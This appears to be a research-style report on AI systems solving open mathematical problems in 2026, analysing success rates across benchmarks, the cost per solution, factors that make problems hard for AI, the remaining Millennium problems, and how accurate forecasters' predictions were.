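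Requiring a Lean proof probably lowers the score. If a model finds a correct argument that relies on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, it must first formalize that theorem within the same $300 budget. The test also could not include the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI had begun training four days before the results came out.

### Little-studied conjectures about number sequences

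The same research group obtained far higher rates on easier material. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database of sequences such as the primes, and contributors often add conjectures to its entries. Tsoukalas and colleagues had collected 2,649 of these conjectures and asked Gemini to select 500 that were interesting and suitable for automated proof but not famous. They wrote the selected conjectures in Lean and dropped eight for technical reasons. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the remaining 492 to ordinary language models with a few simple tools.

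Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures, or 30 percent of the list, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. GPT-5.5 settled 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines an evolutionary search with a specialised proving system, had earlier settled 9 percent of the same list. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 percent of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the limit raised to $200 each. Neither access to the library of papers nor a more sophisticated agent made a difference.

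Few of these conjectures had received much attention. One prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them, and 47 percent concern sequences whose database entries have no links or references. A few of the formal statements are also faulty. When Adamczewski rechecked the Opus 4.8 solutions with a second program, five were excluded because their statements were defective and two others passed for the first time, which left 144.

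In the study, the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the budget, with no clear plateau at $200. A forecaster can expect more money to produce more solutions, but each extra solution costs much more than the last.

### Problems whose answers a program can check

Two other tests avoid formal proofs by asking for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a polynomial with a stated property. HorizonMath has 101 such problems. Some ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, some for a better solution to an optimisation problem, and some for an object that may not exist. A program compares a proposed formula with the decimal value to high precision, and a language model rejects answers that just write out the digits. A formula can pass and still be wrong, so a pass on HorizonMath is weaker evidence than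 a Lean proof. HorizonMath describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

Each problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has its own checking program, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts. According to He, who took part, about 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities in May 2026 to write the problems. The proposers and referees then graded each problem by how much a solution would matter. By autumn, ten of the 49 problems had solutions.

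| Grade | Posed | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All | 49 | 10 | 20% |

The numbers in the table are far too small to conclude from it that breakthroughs are easier for AI than solid results. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

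Of the ten solved problems, AI systems solved five alone and people working with AI solved the other five. The joint solutions include the major advance (a counterexample in the theory of committee elections) and the breakthrough (on methods for proving numbers irrational). AI alone had therefore solved five of the 40 problems in the lower two grades and none of the nine in the upper two. This is at most a hint that AI alone does worse on the upper grades, because even at its lower-grade rate it would be expected to solve only about one of the nine.

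The 20 percent is also not a success rate per attempt. *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that in its own tests, Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run. But outsiders can submit solutions too, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers anyone access to the checking programs for a fee. Nobody has published how many attempts it took to produce the ten solutions.

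Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind. If so, 29 to 44 of the 49 are solvable, and the ten solved are 23 to 34 percent of those. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this difficulty, because a model can succeed by disproving a false conjecture.

A project called First Proof removes the uncertainty in another way, by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Unlike open problems, these were all known to have short proofs.

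### OpenAI's release of October 2026

OpenAI made by far the largest set of attempts. On 6 October, it published 722 papers on 372 problems, all from the internal model that had settled Navier–Stokes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported a result on about 9 percent of them.

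Other figures have been cited for this release, including 377 and 706. OpenAI has kept revising the collection, which could explain why 377 differs by five results. The 706 is too large to be a count of problems but is close to the number of papers, so it is probably a count of papers from a different version. Because there are nearly two papers per problem, dividing papers by problems attempted would give a success rate of 18 percent, twice the correct figure.

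A result is also not always a solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the release down four days later.

| What one counts | Share of the 372 | Number | Share of about 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved | 63% | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Only special cases solved | 27% | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | about 156 | 3.9% |

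Of the 372 results, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 in the first four days. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. Leech reports general agreement that the release ranges from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. More errors are likely to emerge in the results without Lean proofs, so the 3.9 percent figure is the safest, and the 5.9 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of what will survive.

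These rates are impressive given how important some of the problems are. The release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems on a public website. That is 18 percent of the 500, though OpenAI may not have attempted all of them, and twice the rate for the release as a whole. The ranking is rough, but it gives no sign that the model succeeded only on the obscure problems on the list.

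Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent success rate with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The same model could well produce both rates, because a company that starts with the problems its mathematicians consider most promising will succeed less often as it works through the rest. OpenAI has not described how it chose the 4,000 problems, so nobody outside the company can say which rate would apply to a new list.

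### What the published papers report

Relying on papers alone would make AI look much more successful. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as constructing part of a proof. These 1,712 papers discuss named open problems 717 times.

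| Status according to the authors | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 329 | 46% |
| Disproved | 181 | 25% |
| Partly solved | 93 | 13% |
| Still open | 103 | 14% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2% |

On these figures, the authors had fully solved 71 percent of the problems. But mathematicians rarely write papers about problems on which they and their chatbot made no progress. If they wrote up every success and one failure in 25, a true success rate of 9 percent would produce the same 71 percent. Out of 100 attempts, they would write nine papers on successes and about 3.6 on failures.

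The labels are also unreliable. Jin and colleagues had a language model assign them from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics. The survey is better evidence of how much mathematicians use AI than of how often it succeeds. The share of papers with a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.4 percent in March to 14.1 percent in August, so the number of published solutions would have grown severalfold even if the success rate had stayed the same.

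A second collection, *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), has the opposite problem because its compilers determined the proportion of solved problems. They gathered 12,151 records of research problems, 93 percent of them in mathematics, from 62 sources. They used these records and recent papers to build a test of 200 problems, of which 110 were solved during 2026 and 90 are still open. The 55 percent that were solved is not a success rate, because the team searched for solved problems in nine separate sweeps and kept those with a well-documented solution.

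The 110 solved problems do show how much of the recent progress came from AI. In 55 cases the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and in another 36 the authors disclose some help from AI. The share solved mainly by AI rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 between July and September. But Yao and colleagues could find and verify solutions by AI companies more easily than those in ordinary papers, because the companies' solutions attract attention and often come with Lean code.

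They also tested whether AI agents could rediscover the solutions. Seven agents worked on 40 of the solved problems without internet access, and the best agent solved seven. Most of the successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. With internet access, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after downloading the published answer. The agents solved none of the ten open problems in the sample unless someone had already published a solution.

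Several agents stopped long before their time ran out, so the closed-book score understates what they could do. But a published AI solution is weak evidence that AI systems in general can solve the problem, because it may be the best of many systems' attempts, most of which went unreported.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Problems | Limit per problem | Check | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
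| Aletheia, January | About 700 listed Erdős problems | Not stated | Experts | 13, of which 4 new | 1.9% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May | 353 Erdős statements | Not stated | Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 little-studied conjectures | $50 | Lean | 147 | 30% |
| OEIS Open subset, Claude Fable 5 | 100 of the same | $200 | Lean | 44 | 44% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 important conjectures | $300, one attempt | Lean | 2 | 3% |
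| The same, with further attempts | The same 68 | Varied | Lean | 5 | 7% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 49 graded problems | None overall | Program, then a mathematician | 10, of which 5 by AI alone | 20% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | Not stated | Lean for 42% of results | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9% |
| Papers with AI contributions | 717 records | None | Authors' own account | 510 | 71% |

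These success rates vary more with the choice of problems than with anything else. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 percent of the problems in the OEIS subset, for at most $200 per problem, but none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, for $300 per problem. Both tests required Lean proofs, and Epoch AI's researchers ran both with similar tools.

AI scores higher still on problems with known answers. By the summer of 2026, the Claude Fable series had reached about 90 percent on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath test, for which professional mathematicians set research-style questions with numerical answers. A question whose author already knows the answer is within reach of existing methods, but an open problem may not be. The results on open problems contradict one commentator's conclusion that AI can solve the typical well-defined research problem 90 percent of the time.

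The tests also differ in what they count as success. OpenAI's 372 results include special cases, which would earn no credit on FrontierMath Erdős. Success rates are even higher under a looser standard. By one count, AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, made progress on 23 of 67 problems, but progress can mean a better bound on a quantity whose exact value remains unknown.

Some of the rates describe a single attempt and others the combined efforts of everyone who tried. On FrontierMath Erdős, giving the same model more attempts and more money raised the rate from 3 to 7 percent. The models also differ, since AlphaProof Nexus used a Gemini model from February and GPT-6 Astra was new in September. Sorting the rows by date wouldn't reveal a trend, because the problems changed too. Only comparisons within one test, such as Astra's two solutions against none for the four other models,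 show that newer systems are better.

### What a solution costs

If each attempt costs B dollars and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs B/p dollars. For FrontierMath Erdős this is $300 / 0.03 = $10,000. The two successful attempts cost $233 on average, so almost all of the money went on the 66 failures. The success rate is very uncertain, so the true cost per success could be anywhere between about $3,000 and $80,000.

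The further attempts were less productive. Adamczewski and Bloom report that all the runs together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Someone willing to spend $10,000 should expect to solve one problem from a list of similar ones, but should not expect to solve any particular one. A tenth or twentieth attempt at the same problem is worth much less than a first attempt at a new one.

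Published costs often exclude failed attempts. Adamczewski gives an average of $10 per conjecture solved by Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open, with a maximum of $47, so the average can only cover successful attempts. If the 345 failures each reached the $50 limit, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. If the observed relation between spending and success held, raising the limit to $500 would solve about ten more conjectures in every hundred. Each of those would cost nearly $3,000, because the 60 or so still unsolved would also use up the larger budget.

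OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result in the October release took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost of this at between $100 and $1,000. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost including failures was between $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 results, and between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. Failures may have cost more, since a model that finds no proof tends to keep running until it reaches its limit.

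Those estimates are based on different problems and different models, but for serious open problems they overlap at around $10,000, which is less than a university spends on a doctoral student in a year. The Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars, hundreds of times as much.

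## What makes a problem easier or harder for AI?

AI systems do far better on the little-studied OEIS conjectures than on the Erdős problems that Bloom chose for their importance. A forecaster would like to know why, and whether the same reason makes the unsolved Millennium problems hard for AI. Mathematicians have proposed several explanations, but results from 2026 contradict the strong versions of most of them.

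### Problems whose answers a computer can check

A checkable answer helps an AI system because developers can use the results of the checks to train the model, and the model can keep searching until a checking program accepts a proof.

*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the First Proof organisers had no such program in February and had to judge the answers to their first ten problems themselves. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a model will produce a confident solution 90 percent of the time. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked at some of the proofs in circulation and thought most were bogus.

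*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* compares OpenAI to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, because its most impressive results come from the few areas that suit the method. This reasonably explains why mathematics is ahead of other fields. It explains much less about why AI solves one conjecture before another, since a proof in almost any branch of mathematics can in principle be written in Lean. A model can also succeed without Lean. About 216 of OpenAI's 372 October results came without a complete Lean proof, and mathematicians checked the unit distance disproof by reading it.

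Within mathematics, a bigger difference is how hard the problem is to state correctly, as Douglas and colleagues found with Yang–Mills theory. If the formal statement is too weak, the checker will accept a proof before the model has solved the intended problem.

### Gowers's argument about hints

Someone who tries one arrangement after another may never find out whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed, but the hint "look at the colours" makes the question easy. Every domino covers one black and one white square. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists.

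Gowers proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. In his contribution to the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues, he imagines a book of general hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes. If k is the total length of the necessary hints in bits, and t is the time an expert needs to finish the proof once they have the hints, the difficulty is roughly

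2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints can try every possible sequence of k bits. Suppose the book has 1,024 hints, so each takes 10 bits to specify, and testing one takes a minute. Finding a proof that needs one hint takes at most 17 hours. Finding one that needs two in a row takes up to two years, because there are about a million pairs. Ten thousand agents working in parallel could search all the pairs in under two hours, but that speedup makes up for only about 13 bits, little more than one hint.

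This would fit the results on the little-studied conjectures, where each tenfold increase in the budget led to solutions for roughly another ten percent of the list. Ten times the computing can replace 3.3 more bits of hint, whatever the starting point. If the conjectures' hint lengths are spread evenly, each tenfold increase should add about the same number of solutions.

Gowers adds that an unexpected hint gives more information than its length suggests. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to state, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But he had thought a little about the unit distance conjecture, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Someone who considers a conjecture 95 percent likely to be true gains about 4.3 bits of information from learning that it is false.

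Gowers estimates that the hints for the unit distance disproof were fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the *Remarks*, believes the group would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one together as they spent studying the AI's. Gowers contrasts the disproof with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture, which used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He suspects that the hint sequence for that proof would be quite a bit longer, and that AI could not yet find such proofs. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured the length of either sequence.

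Gowers also doubted that the limit would last even two years. He wrote that it could last only if AI searches the space of hints much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no obvious sign of that in the model's reasoning. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than they had looked.

That was in May, and he was proved right within months. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to fit to his measure, because Alpöge supplied some of the hints when he chose the simplified setting and the two ideas to combine. Claude then found at least one very surprising step without Alpöge's help. Researchers could test the argument directly by giving a model the hints to a difficult proof one at a time and recording how many it needs. Hint length is a good way to think about difficulty, but forecasters can't get numbers from it until someone runs this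 test on a range of problems.

### Do the greatest problems need new theory?

Many mathematicians expected the most famous problems to stay unsolved because familiar techniques would not be enough. Litt writes in the *Remarks* that, in his experience, a clever argument rarely settles a well-known open problem without new theory, though he mentions exceptions such as Hao Huang's short proof of the sensitivity conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute likewise describes its problems as challenges to develop new structures and methods.

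Sceptics could combine this with the premise that AI only recombines what is in its training data, and conclude that AI would not solve the greatest problems soon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that they would have been wrong. Either the proof did not need new theory, or Claude and Alpöge created some.

Several results from 2026 suggest that known techniques can solve more problems than people thought. The unit distance disproof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof both extended existing methods. So did a proof about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of the result in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says the AI proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further by using tricks that specialists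 in other fields probably knew.

Other proofs contain ideas that experts did not recognise. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written and said it invents a "completely new bizarre code", using a recursive construction unlike the codes that researchers in the area had used. James Maynard of Oxford said of Claude's August result on the zeta function that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the AI seemed to have provided one (Scientific American, *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*).

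OpenAI's model also got around a known obstacle in its October work on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the problem had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable formula. The model's argument does not use such a definition.

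These examples suggest that AI can do more than recombine known methods, although a new device inside one proof is less than a theory. Tao treats theory building as separate from solving problems and at least as important. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, used simple statistical language models to score AI and human texts on the same 11 problems. The human papers scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher on explaining methods and 1.1 higher on raising further questions. These scores measure how the texts are written, so an AI proof could contain a new theory that its write-up doesn't make clear. If AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they know whether it contains a new theory.

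### Counterexamples and general proofs

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Bloom was also less surprised once he heard that the result was a counterexample.

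The model's reasoning gave some support to this view. Arul Shankar, another contributor to the *Remarks*, noticed that the model spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample to a conjecture that experts believed. Two months later, a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, and by midsummer it was reasonable to suspect that finding counterexamples was AI's main strength.

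The October release ruled out the strong form of the claim. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. The general proofs of the following weeks included one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that, in every polynomial of a certain kind in yes-or-no variables, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on the value. Because the result covers every such polynomial, no search through examples could have established it.

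AI may still be better at counterexamples than at proofs. Testing this would require knowing how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried were false conjectures, since only those can have a counterexample. The table shows the success rates under four assumptions about that number, treating every problem as a conjecture and every disproof as a counterexample.

| Assumed share of false conjectures | Success rate on false conjectures | Success rate on true conjectures |
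|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 21% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 14.7% |

If fewer than about a fifth of the conjectures were false, the model did better on the false ones. Mathematicians seldom publish conjectures they expect to fail, so a low share is plausible, but there is no reliable estimate. Ding's set of 11 problems is too small to provide one, since its three disproofs are compatible with a true share anywhere from 6 to 61 percent. It is also not always clear what counts as a disproof. For example, a fluid flow that breaks down is a counterexample to smoothness, but constructing it took a long proof.

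### Problems that few people had tried

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved in the winter were open mainly because mathematicians had ignored them. Andrew Sutherland told Howlett that most are individual problems whose solutions need not have wider implications. By then, AI had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by finding old papers. Howlett concluded that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems, a judgement that held until the unit distance result in May.

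The problem behind that result was famous, but the approach that solved it had been neglected. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and Erdős offered $500 for an answer in either direction. Most of these mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture. Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the counterexample: time to spend on the problem, a serious intention to disprove the conjecture, belief that the old construction could be generalised, and enough knowledge of a distant part of number theory. Few people met all four conditions.

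Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. In another case, Quanta Magazine reports, Alpöge and AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Connections between distant fields can also go unexplored. In the spring, AI solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem by linking number theory to the theory of random processes. According to Tao, cited in heise online's *Creative solution*, the literature had not made this connection so explicit before.

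Neglect could explain the higher success rates on little-studied conjectures, but so could difficulty, since the problems left on the famous lists are harder as well as better studied. Separating the two effects would require comparing problems of equal difficulty that have received different amounts of attention, and nobody knows how to measure a problem's difficulty before it is solved.

An AI's failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that the problem is beyond AI if little was spent on the attempt. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Five weeks later, the company settled Navier–Stokes with a newer model and computing that cost several million dollars.

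### The Millennium problems that remain

陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, lists the Yang–Mills mass gap, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and P versus NP as still open on 29 November. There are only 15 ways to choose two problems from six, so anyone who compares a few dozen features will probably find one that, by chance, separates the two solved problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, from these four.

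Mathematicians have worked on all four problems for decades, so none of them is easier for AI because of neglect. OpenAI's attempt on them in September lasted only about two days, so its failure is little evidence of how hard they are for AI.

The existence result has given researchers a definite theory in which to study the mass gap, a minimum energy above that of empty space. Computer simulations suggest that the gap exists, so a proof is more likely than a disproof. Douglas and colleagues' tests should make the mass gap problem's formal statement easier to check.

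The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts how plentiful an equation's fractional solutions are from how strongly a related function vanishes at one point. Mathematicians have proved this part of the conjecture when the function does not vanish there or vanishes only to first order. Beyond those cases, they have no general way to produce the solutions the conjecture predicts, so it may well need new theory. In May, Litt noted that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, which includes both this conjecture and the Hodge conjecture, but he expected that to change. By November, OpenAI had partial results on both conjectures.

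A disproof seems most plausible for the Hodge conjecture. In 1961, Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch found counterexamples to the version with whole-number coefficients, and the evidence for the version that remains open is thin. AI might help find a disproof by pursuing unpopular directions. But a counterexample would be hard to check, because someone would have to show that no combination of algebraic equations produces a given topological feature.

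P versus NP is far easier to state formally than the Hodge conjecture, and it is the only one of the four for which mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods must fail. There are three main barriers to a proof that P and NP differ:

- **Relativization.** Suppose every program may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one fixed type of question instantly. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from NP with others. An argument that works equally well with any oracle therefore cannot settle the question.
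- **Natural proofs.** A common plan is to find an easily tested property that most functions have but that quickly computable functions lack. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from the imitations used in cryptography. If that cryptography is secure, the plan fails.
- **Algebrization.** Researchers had got past the first barrier by replacing logical formulas with polynomials. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique is not enough either.

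The proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern programs that only add and multiply, so they don't overcome these barriers. The natural-proofs barrier has no equally well-supported counterpart for such programs. The lower bounds are also modest. Aaronson gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), meaning the number of steps grows at least as fast as n raised to a small multiple of the cube root of log n. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

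On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

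Experts have been wrong in the other direction too. In October, OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) describes the result as overturning a foundational assumption. The hypothesis was that a standard logic puzzle with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Its failure does not imply that P equals NP, since the puzzle could still need 2^√n steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. But it weakens the case for trusting specialists' intuitions about which problems are hard.

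In Gowers's terms, the three barriers are hints about where not to look, so they shorten the search but don't point to a solution. The Unique Games proof suggests that AI can get past such obstacles. Moshkovitz complained that the paper doesn't explain why the earlier work it uses can be applied despite known impossibility results, but the proof has a Lean certificate.

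## What did forecasters predict, and how did they do?

Specialists misjudged which problems were hard for AI. Most forecasts published between 2022 and November 2026 gave dates for AI solving these problems that were too late, some by decades, but a few came close. Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold change from day to day, so the table gives the month each one was recorded.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
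|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts in an FRI tournament | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | AI can solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem | Even odds by about 2050 | Happened in 2026 |
| By January 2025 | 182 Metaculus users | Someone solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | 58% | Two proofs in 2026 |
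| Before July 2025 | 73 Metaculus users | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| Around January 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Best AI score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| July 2025 | Manifold traders | AI alone solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% | Navier–Stokes in September 2026, not yet in a journal |
| August–September 2025 | 277 experts on FRI's panel | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 | 10%, 20% and 60% | Two proofs in 2026, Clay decision pending |
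| Late 2025 | Dan Mayland, superforecaster | The same | 2%, 40% and 80% | The same |
| October 2025 | 16 Manifold traders | AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 18% | Probably met in October 2026 |
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus users | Someone solves the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 | November 2026 |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | An independent AI solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 | Not yet |
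| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% | September 2026 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters on FRI's panel | Someone solves another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% | November 2026 |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps 2050 | November 2026 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus users | Someone solves the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | Announced days later |

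### How bad were the misses?

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the superforecasters' 10 percent comes from the thirteenth round of FRI's panel. The Clay Mathematics Institute could not have recognised a new solution by the end of the year, so the forecasters presumably had an earlier milestone in mind. If the Riemann proof counts, their Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. An uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.25. If no proof had appeared, the 10 percent forecast would have scored 0.01.

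The 5 percent forecast from the summer has a Brier score of 0.90. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Those two scores are close, although the experts gave the event nearly four times as much probability. The Brier score separates small probabilities poorly, so it is of limited use for rare events.

One bad score proves little about a forecaster. Several bad scores are stronger evidence only if the events are independent. Three independent events with probabilities of 2.3, 5 and 10 percent would all happen about once in 9,000 tries. But these bad scores have a common cause, since all three forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It would be fairer to count them as one large mistake that several groups repeated.

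People also tend to quote the forecasts that failed and overlook those that succeeded, such as the 1 percent forecast on clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which was right and scores 0.0001. Pooled forecasts generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

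### Test scores were easier to predict

FRI collected the Olympiad forecasts in a 2022 tournament. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) includes the claim that the experts "were all wrong". FRI has also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the standard tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

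Experts again underestimated AI progress. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025 that asked how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so its underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. A reader also commented on FRI's post that earlier models had between them already solved three of the 15.

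Forecasters did much better in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI reports that the survey's 421 respondents forecast what the best FrontierMath score would be a year later. The best score was 2 percent when the survey opened and rose to 24 percent when OpenAI presented its model o3. The median forecast was 40 percent, less than a percentage point from the actual result.

These respondents were predicting only one year ahead, and they could extrapolate from a published number. They also followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but this optimism doesn't explain their accuracy, because those who expected such machines later did about as well. They were less accurate on other questions. They predicted 62 percent on a computer security test where the best system reached 82, and 88 percent on a programming test where it reached 81.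 They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Forecasters have no such number to follow for a famous open problem. AI had solved none of the Millennium problems by August 2026, and a count of zero looks the same a year before the first solution as it does a week before.

### The expert panel's reasons

Katja Grace of AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 of them answered questions on topics from folding laundry to the end of humanity. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top journal after about 22 years, and expected it to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem. AI did both within three years of that survey.

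Researchers gave few reasons for their answers in that survey. The best source of reasons is FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes it as a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. LEAP's second round included the Millennium question, which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered (*Wave 2*, 2025).

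All these groups had similar median forecasts, so expertise made little difference. Individual forecasts varied far more. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance for 2030, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave 95 percent or more, and the least confident tenth gave 10 percent or less.

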